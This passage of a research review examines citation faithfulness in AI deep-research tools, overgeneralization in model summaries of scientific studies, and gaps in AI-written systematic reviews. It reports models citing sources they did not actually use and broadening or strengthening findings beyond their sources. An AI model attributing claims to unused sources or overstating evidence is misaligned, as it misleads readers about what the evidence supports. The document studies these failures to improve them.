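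About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations. In those cases the notes supported the sentence but the orchestrator had lost the source, which a developer can hope to fix. The other 30% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, because 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that model quality explains the difference. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and MS-Agent's on GPT-5, while TrajectoryKit used the much smaller gpt-oss-20b throughout. This remains a hypothesis, because Hirsch and colleagues did not run the same system with different models.

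The method makes mistakes. Two graduate students independently labelled 50 AI-Q sentences, and a third person settled disagreements. The students' initial agreement was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The automated test gave the same label as the humans for 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62) and picked the same supporting passages for 75%. With about a quarter of labels in dispute, the large differences between steps are believable, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on. Nobody checked the labels for the other two systems. The test also skipped tables in the reports, where a scientific review would put many of its numbers.

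### Citations that come after the answer

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such citations cannot show where the answer came from. They call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

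A model that writes its citations along with the text can also cite a document it didn't use. For example, it may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever retrieved document mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*, and in their experiment it affected up to 57% of citations.

When checking a finished review, a reader most needs the cited paper to contain the number, however the model chose that paper. But choosing a source by resemblance is risky for statistics, because papers about the same trial closely resemble each other. A model could cite the Swedish trial's final paper for an interim figure, and the citation would still look correct.

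Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily superficial similarities in wording can change which passage a model cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, a question and five passages, and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

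To find out how many such changes the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cited the passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

The second term is zero in the main version of the test because the researchers chose only passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. The attributable rate was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third such set, and 2.9% on a set that used other web pages.

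Subtracting the baseline matters more in another version, in which the planted words went into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate can't be attributed to the planted words. Wallat and colleagues reported rates without subtracting a baseline. They also used a far larger model and a different counting rule, so the missing subtraction alone can't explain why their 57% is so much higher.

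The planted words add a little support to the passage, so there is some reason for a model to switch to it, but the passage is still a worse source than the one the model had.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The experiment could reliably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

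### Does the model decide to cite separately?

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it one short document with each. The document contained the answer in the "clean" run and was a similar sentence about something else in the "corrupted" run. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

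Once the model had written the answer, van Dort and Heuss compared how strongly it favoured an opening bracket, which would start a citation, over a full stop. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how far this preference moved:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 0 means that inserting values from the clean run into the corrupted run made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

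The values at the word "Uganda" in the question were important. The question was identical in both runs, so those values probably encode whether the same name had already appeared in the document. No component could produce a citation by itself, but disrupting certain components in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour.

The values at the answer itself were not among the strongest influences on citation, as they should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely heavily on matching names. In support of this, they found that amplifying the citation-promoting components by 20% made the model supply more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed but barely changed its answers.

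This suggests that citing and answering are separable but doesn't prove it. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how many internal components the two processes share. Their irrelevant documents were also about different subjects, so matching names was enough to solve the task. A better test would include a document about Uganda that never mentions the capital. Llama-3.1-8B is also much smaller than the models that now write long reports.

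The same amplification helped much less on questions that required the model to combine several documents. Across 6,808 such questions, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on the results from AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues tried two remedies separately on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator raw extracts from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes, which removes the least reliable step. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation.

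| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the benchmark's quality score. The figures after ± are standard errors, so the five-point gains are only about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be clearer, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one. The gain in precision from using extracts is somewhat more convincing.

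The extra instruction seems to have changed the kind of error as well as the number. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of the errors to 13%, but citation errors of every kind fell only from 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's total, so other citation errors must have become a larger share. The model probably followed the instruction by adding citations more often, but did not always add enough.

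Even with extracts, about 30% of the claims that needed support lacked it. Replacing the notes with extracts is still sensible for statistics, because an extract keeps the original wording around a number, but it helps only if the extract is long enough to include the group and the denominator.

### OpenScholar's cycle of drafting and criticism

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tries to catch errors while it writes. It retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, then critiques and revises it. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) reports that the system searches the full text of papers, which matters for numbers that don't appear in an abstract.

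The developers published their evaluation in *Nature* in February 2026. Sixteen scientists compared answers from several systems with answers by human experts, and preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51% of the time. The figure rose to 70% when the developers ran the same process with the larger GPT-4o as the writer, and was 32% for GPT-4o without that process. The University of Washington also says that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as the experts did.

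The preference scores are weak evidence about whether statistics keep their sources. Times Higher Education reports that the two versions of OpenScholar wrote an average of 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the human answers. It also reports that the scientists liked the greater breadth and depth of OpenScholar's answers. A longer answer that covers more studies can be more useful even if it omits every denominator. The comparison does show that the process around GPT-4o made a large difference to its output.

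OpenScholar's lead was smaller on an automated measure of correctness. It beat GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2, another literature tool, by 5.5%, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026). The developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Self-criticism is also limited by the retrieved text. If a passage gives "1.55" without a unit, a critic reading the same passage cannot supply one. The critic has to detect the missing unit and search again, or the revised draft will be just as hard to check.

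OpenScholar did worse in a later test. Singh and colleagues compared several systems on 100 computer science questions and scored their citations for precision and recall. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 25.9 out of 100. Ai2 Scholar QA, which Ai2 developed from the same line of work, scored 48.1 or 52.1 depending on which Claude model wrote the answers. Singh and colleagues were testing their own product, and the two systems used different models, so the design of Scholar QA can't explain the whole difference. Their scoring also treated every sentence as a claim, which lowers the score of any report with uncited background. Both results can be true if the human experts' citations would also have scored poorly under this rule.

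### Choosing the quotation before writing the sentence

Scholar QA collects quotations before it writes, which reverses the usual order. It retrieves passages, keeps the 50 most relevant, and has a model extract verbatim quotations from each paper. The model then plans the sections, assigns quotations to each, and writes one section at a time from its quotations. A reader who clicks on a citation often sees the excerpt that the model used.

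*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) had proposed a stricter version of this idea. The model first selects spans of text from the sources, then decides which spans each sentence will use, and only then writes the sentence. Because the model chooses the sources before it writes, it doesn't have to search for a plausible match later. For the mammography figure, the selected span would have to include "1.55", "per 1,000" and the name of the group.

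A system can also enforce the plan with ordinary software. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a deep research agent, the model writing a section receives only the quotations assigned to that section. A filter then deletes and logs any citation to a source outside that set. The model can still mix up two quotations within the set, and deleting a bad citation leaves the sentence with less support than it appeared to need.

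A system that relies strictly on quotations can fail to answer the question. Singh and colleagues at first restricted Scholar QA to quotations, and when its search found little of relevance, it described the quotations it had instead of answering. More than 30% of the benchmark questions also called for background that they did not mention. The developers therefore let the model write from memory where necessary and label such text "LLM Memory". Readers can't use the label to verify a statement, but they know that the statement isn't drawn from a paper. A sensible rule for scientific reviews would be to allow general background from memory under that label, but not statistics.

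Scholar QA's users seem content with the compromise, since 85% of their 2,433 ratings were positive. But incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint in the neutral or negative written feedback.

### Pointing to the exact words

A reader given only a link to a 20-page paper has a lot of searching to do. A citation to a span, meaning an exact stretch of text, removes most of that work. The system from Recski and colleagues goes further and returns only spans copied from papers, with no generated answer, which rules out invented wording.

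The system still has to choose the right words to copy, which is difficult. Recski and colleagues had language-technology researchers mark the useful spans in 100 passages retrieved for 20 queries. They then measured how well several models' selections overlapped with the human ones, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The best model, which had only 150 million parameters and was trained on selections made by a much larger model, scored 53.6. The best general-purpose language model scored 48.7.

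People find the task hard too. For one query, the annotators cut a 4,700-character passage to a 92-character sentence but kept about three quarters of another. Some disagreement about where a useful span ends is therefore unavoidable, so a score of 53.6 doesn't mean that nearly half the selections were useless.

The rule for tables is a bigger problem for statistics. Annotators highlighted the caption of each relevant table. This leads a reader to the right table, but a table of screening results may contain dozens of numbers, so a citation for 1.55 also needs to identify the row and column.

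### One record for each number

A more thorough solution is to store each statistic as a record with separate fields instead of as part of a sentence. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does this for neutron scattering, a technique for studying materials, by extracting facts from papers into a fixed form. Each record includes the place in the source where the evidence appears, a list of missing fields, any automatic checks it failed, the extraction method and a review status. A new record is a proposal until a person accepts or rejects it.

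Here is how a record of this kind might look for the statement that AI support led to 12% fewer interval cancers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 12% lower |
| Calculation | 1 − 0.88, where 0.88 is the ratio of 1.55 to 1.76 |
| Unit of the two rates | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened |
| Groups | AI-supported reading (1.55); double reading without AI (1.76) |
| Time point | Up to the next screening round, or two years after the last scheduled one |
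| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the ratio: 0.65 to 1.18 |
| Source | Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026, "Findings" paragraph of the abstract |
| Group sizes | 53,043 and 52,872, from The ASCO Post's summary of the trial |
| Missing | Exact quotation and its position; group sizes from the paper itself |
| Review status | Proposed |

The record lists separate sources for the group sizes and the result, which a single citation at the end of a sentence would not do. It also shows that somebody calculated the 12% from a ratio, so readers won't search the paper for a number that may not be there.

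Separate fields allow simple automatic checks. A program could multiply 1.55 per 1,000 by 53,043 women, which gives about 82 cancers, and compare the result with the count in the paper. It could also check that a part never exceeds the whole, which would catch the trade-news table's false rate of 89 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Jacobson and colleagues' software also checks whether a supporting quotation appears in the cited passage, appears elsewhere in the paper, matches only approximately or cannot be found. They warn that a genuine quotation can still be attached to the wrong field or material. For example, in the mammography record, the software could find "1.55" in the abstract and wrongly assign it to the women screened without AI.

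An early trial suggests that such errors are common. The system extracted 43 facts from two papers, and in a preliminary review a person marked only 11 as correct. The reviewer also rejected five of the seven links the system proposed between facts in different papers. The sample is tiny and comes from a specialized field, and the extraction relied on Gemma, a family of small open-weight models. Still, the results are a good reason to keep each fact's review status in its record and to keep unreviewed numbers out of a clinical review.

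### What a good pointer cannot fix

Grounding ties a statement to a source, but the source can still be wrong. A record drawn from a flawed trial would be just as complete as the one above, with an exact quotation, the right denominator and a working link.

A writer can also record a source correctly but misread it. The mammography record includes the confidence interval, but a writer could still state that AI support prevents interval cancers. A record also does not show whether a result applies to the question at hand. Jacobson and colleagues had to judge this by hand when they used papers on one crystal to help them study a related one. They used the extracted facts to choose a model to test, not as facts about the crystal they were studying.

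## Why do summaries drop the conditions attached to a finding?

A model can cite the right study and still report its result too broadly. In one trial, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in these patients. The summary gets the drug, patients and outcome right but leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. This is an *overgeneralization*, a claim broader than the one in the text it summarizes.

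The example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They began with four models in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025, so their results describe models that are now well out of date.

### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals that cover several fields. The newer models summarized only the medical half. The researchers looked for three shifts in how each text stated its results.

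| Shift | Original abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a specific group to a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, more of those given aspirin than enoxaparin had symptomatic blood clots within 90 days | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations (LLaMA 3.3) |
| From past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
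| From description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with heart disease (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A *generic* is a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a number or a word such as "many". For example, "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. Peters and Chin-Yee called a text's conclusions *generalized* if they contained at least one generic, present-tense result or recommendation, and *restricted* if they contained none.

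Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who did not know where each text came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95), so the categories are reasonably clear.

One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the model also presented an association as a cause, which is a more serious error.

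### Where the 73% comes from

The study's best-known figure, that models overgeneralized in up to 73% of cases, comes from LLaMA 3.3 summarizing the medical abstracts when prompted not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions, compared with 93 of the model's 100 summaries, a difference of 73 percentage points.

This subtraction could hide summaries narrower than their abstracts, but LLaMA 3.3 produced none with this prompt. It therefore broadened the conclusions of 73 of the 80 abstracts that had restricted ones (91%).

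The table shows how many texts out of 100 had generalized conclusions for each model and prompt. The "simple" prompt only asked for a summary. The "systematic" prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.

| Text | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
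| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the simple prompt, this was true within the LLaMA and Claude families, and among OpenAI's models until ChatGPT-4.5 reversed the trend. However, DeepSeek, a newer model, did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo (46 versus 50).

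None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science. That recommendation is well supported for Claude 2, which did not broaden conclusions overall, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts contained. Claude 3.7's 40 generalized conclusions did not differ significantly from the abstracts (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's 41 did (p = 0.047), so a difference of one summary helped put the two models in different categories. Peters and Chin-Yee had also set a stricter threshold of 0.025 to allow for running several analyses, by which five of the ten models overgeneralized significantly, rather than the six they report. Claude 3.7 probably did broaden conclusions somewhat, but 100 summaries were too few to be sure.

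### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also examined experts' summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. These summaries, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did differ significantly from the articles, and their odds of containing such conclusions were 4.85 times those of the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

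The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad claim, the odds would be 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 4.85 would then mean that 55% of the models' summaries contained one, which is 2.7 times as many. The paper also reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions. This must also be a ratio of odds, because nothing can be 39 times as common as something that happens 20% of the time.

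The difference from the experts is still large, but it applies to only one group of writers. Peters and Chin-Yee note that *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that media coverage inflates about 30% of scientific findings. The comparison with experts also left out Claude, so it doesn't show how the most cautious models would compare.

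### Is a broader claim a worse one?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the models broadened the wording but disputes that this was necessarily a fault. A broader claim may be true, and it may be what most readers would reasonably infer from the study. Grawitch also considers abstracts an unusually cautious standard, because researchers keep them brief and defensible. They interpret their results more freely in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to do some of that interpretation for them.

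This objection is stronger than Grawitch claims, because the study's counts show that the main measure largely tracks verb tense. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and a recommendation such as "should be considered" usually is too. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the counts for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that newly introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both numbers are 41 out of 200.

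Journal style has a large effect on the results. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense, and only 20 of their 100 abstracts had generalized conclusions. The total for all 200 abstracts was 108, so 88 of the 100 from other journals had them. With the simple prompt, each of the four older models generalized in between 83 and 91 of its summaries of those other 100 abstracts, which is almost no net change. Grawitch is right that the standard was cautious, but only for the medical abstracts.

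Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the source text because a person who asks only for a summary wants to know what the source reports. The original researchers may also have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the generalizations, and they do not claim that every broad statement is wrong. They acknowledge that generics can make science easier to understand.

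This is the better standard for an evidence synthesis. A reviewer compares studies to decide how widely a result applies, and can't do that properly if a model's summaries leave out how the studies differed in patients, doses and follow-up times. A review built from such summaries may also overstate how much the studies agree. For a lay reader who wants the gist of one well-supported finding, Grawitch's standard seems more sensible.

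*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The researchers had measured broader conclusions, and the figure came from one model with one prompt. Neither position makes it an error rate. The share of summaries that lost a dose, a comparison group or a time limit would be more useful to someone checking a review, but the researchers did not count this.

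### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the full test on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the models did not reliably broaden the findings in the same ways. Grawitch calls this an anecdote, and a test on one article can't show that the problem has gone away.

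Belem and colleagues ran the closest larger test, which measured certainty instead of scope. Changing "may be due to lung disease" to "is due to lung disease", for example, makes a claim more certain without applying it to more people. The researchers asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them as newspaper reports. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients.

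Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. It compared each pair in both orders to control for any bias towards the version that came first. The table shows the share of outputs in which certainty rose or fell.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
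| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a finding as to lower it. When asked for a news report, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 often used the conventions of science journalism, such as "researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original verbs and phrases, such as "our results show", which probably explains why its results changed least.

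These percentages are uncertain because people disagree about how confident a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people and 240 pairs of sentences, agreement among the raters was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The model's ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did, so the model was a reasonable judge.

Llama 3.3 did badly in both studies. Claude did well in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but not in the other. However, the other study tested Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Sonnet models Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and the two studies measured different things. Newer models can still change the strength of a claim, even when they rewrite only one sentence. We don't know whether the best current models drop a trial's conditions as often as Llama 3.3 did.

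Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could affect deep research agents, which rewrite their material several times. For the scientific findings, however, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

### Prompts and temperature

In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell, from 31 to 24.

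Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who think of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test it. Length might be a simpler explanation. A summary counted as generalized if it contained one broad sentence, so a prompt that produced longer summaries would have given the model more chances to write one. The statistical analysis controlled for temperature, prompt and repeated testing, but not for length.

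Belem and colleagues found that instructions reduced changes in certainty without eliminating them. This is compatible with the result of the original test if the wording of the instruction matters. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what to preserve, while an instruction to keep the doses, patients and time points would. Nobody has compared such prompts in the original test.

Studies disagree about whether it helps to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, and they recommend it for important summaries. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0 because the model always picks the most probable next word, consistently changed the certainty of more claims, mainly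 by making them sound stronger. The models and tasks differed, so both findings may be correct, but lowering the temperature is not a dependable fix.

### Possible causes

Models may broaden claims because they learned from human authors, who often do the same. In a Utrecht University press release, Chin-Yee gives the example of researchers who apply findings from Western samples to all people. But imitation alone doesn't easily explain why a model would broaden a cautious abstract it was given to summarize.

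Training on human feedback could explain why summaries drop these conditions. After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers, the model will learn to produce them. Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this in the lower rate of overgeneralization for ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview. This is weak evidence because it concerns one model, and a preview may already have had this kind of training. A proper test would compare the same model before and after training on human feedback.

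#### Do models find generic claims more convincing?

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked whether models judge broad claims differently from people. They showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people, 240 of whom had postgraduate degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each one applied and how credible it was on five-point scales.

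ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generic claims 1.05 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated it 0.69 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated it about 0.2 points lower than laypeople did. Compared with laypeople, the models also rated generic claims as applying to more people, while both groups of experts rated them as applying to fewer.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. But the models also gave higher credibility ratings to the past-tense and hedged versions, by a similar margin. A general tendency to trust scientific claims doesn't explain why a model would replace "was effective" with "is effective".

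Models may also drop the past tense because they don't treat it as limiting a claim to the people studied. In the survey, when a claim changed from generic to past tense, experts' ratings of its scope fell more than laypeople's, while the models' ratings differed from laypeople's in the opposite direction. This explanation would fit the tense changes in the earlier test, but the survey's results are correlational and can't establish it.

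A more direct question asked for the best way to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek chose that wording 56% of the time and the plain generic only 4% of the time. Yet DeepSeek's summaries in the 2025 test often contained generalized conclusions, so a model's stated preference may be a poor guide to what it writes. (The two tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek.)

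The survey also casts doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's proposal that developers make models report results in the past tense, because laypeople read past-tense claims almost as broadly as generic ones. Using the past tense would improve a model's score on the earlier test, but stating who took part, what they received and for how long would probably help readers more.

#### Do abstracts already claim too much?

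A model may also start from an overstated source. Many search tools can reach only a paper's abstract because the full text is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined about 14,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B rated how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion.

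In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and social sciences, claims were about equally strong in all three sections. If these ratings are right, a model given only the abstract will often get a stronger claim than one also given the discussion.

This counts against Grawitch's view that abstracts are more cautious than discussions, at least for these journals. It may not apply to the leading medical journals in the 2025 test, whose style may be stricter. Thelwall used only one model and one publisher, and did not compare the ratings with human judgments, reasoning that the study was about how models interpret the text.

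Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the abstract that the model had been given, so the broadening they measured came from the model, not from overstated abstracts. Both effects could also occur together, with researchers overstating a result in the abstract and a model then broadening it further.

#### Are models making the source papers bolder?

Researchers now use language models to write and edit their papers, which could make abstracts less cautious before anyone summarizes them. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers from four conferences, 16,754 from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 28,192 from after it. The rate of hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" barely changed,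 from 9.29 to 9.25.

The fall is small in absolute terms. The average abstract had 177 words, so the change amounts to about one fewer hedging word for every 13 abstracts.

Jang and colleagues argue that the pattern fits models removing signs of uncertainty, because a change in research norms would have increased assertive language too. But hedging was already declining before ChatGPT existed. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific papers, cites research from 2021 and 2023 that found hedging becoming less common in academic writing. One of those studies, which Thelwall also describes, found a decline in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021.

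The size of the drop in hedging words is another reason to doubt that language models explain all of it. Jang and colleagues quote an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period, those abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedging words to produce the 22.8% fall. The true share may be higher, because the later papers run to 2025 and machine-learning researchers probably use these tools more than most. Counting hedging words year by year and extending the trend from before 2022 would show how much of the decline language models could explain.

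## Do AI-written reviews report study bias and limitations?

Readers can't tell how far to trust a trial from its doses and time limits alone. A review also needs to assess each study's risk of bias, rate the certainty of the combined evidence, and state its own limits. Researchers have rarely counted how many AI-written reviews do these things. They have more often tested whether models can judge bias when asked, with mixed results.

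### Few audits of finished reviews

Besides PRISMA 2020, such a count could use AMSTAR 2, which grades how well reviewers carried out a systematic review, or SANRA, which scores narrative reviews. In *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) plan to apply PRISMA and AMSTAR 2 to AI-assisted reviews published from 2023 to 2025 and match each with two traditional reviews. They call this one of the first comparisons of its kind and expect to publish in mid-2027.

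Most research so far has tested AI on separate steps of the review process. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review of such tests, covers searching, screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, but not the writing of reviews.

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2026) came closest to auditing AI-written reviews in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*. They gave each model the 18 papers from their own published review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer, along with the review's tables and figures, and asked for a complete systematic review. Five people compared each section of the draft with the human version, using PRISMA 2020 to define what the section should contain. They rated a section "appropriate" if at least 70% of it matched and "inappropriate" if more than half differed. The table shows how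 the six models tested in April 2025 scored on the sections that should report bias and limitations.

| Section | What PRISMA expects there | Appropriate | Partially | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How the reviewers assessed bias and certainty | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Results | The risk of bias in each study and the certainty of the findings | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Discussion | Limits of the evidence and of the review | 0 | 2 | 4 |

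Sollini and colleagues report that the drafts often lacked core PRISMA elements even when the prose looked polished. Length must be one reason, since the shortest draft had only 487 words of main text in which to assess 18 studies, compared with 4,252 in the human review.

We can't tell from these scores how many drafts contained a risk-of-bias assessment, a certainty rating or a limitation statement, because a section could lose marks for other reasons. The human review was the standard, so it could not score badly. The prompts were deliberately simple, to imitate researchers with no special skill in prompting. Newer models with a PRISMA checklist in the prompt would probably do better, though nobody seems to have published that test.

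Other evaluations ignore the issue. DeTemple, Störzer and colleagues (2026), in *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, had three liver surgeons grade short reviews by ten AI tools and four trainee surgeons. The score sheet covered structure, language, grammar, references, relevance, validity and comprehensiveness, but had no item for bias or limitations. A review that never mentioned a weakness in any study could have earned top marks. (The AI tools, which dated from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored worse than the trainees anyway.)

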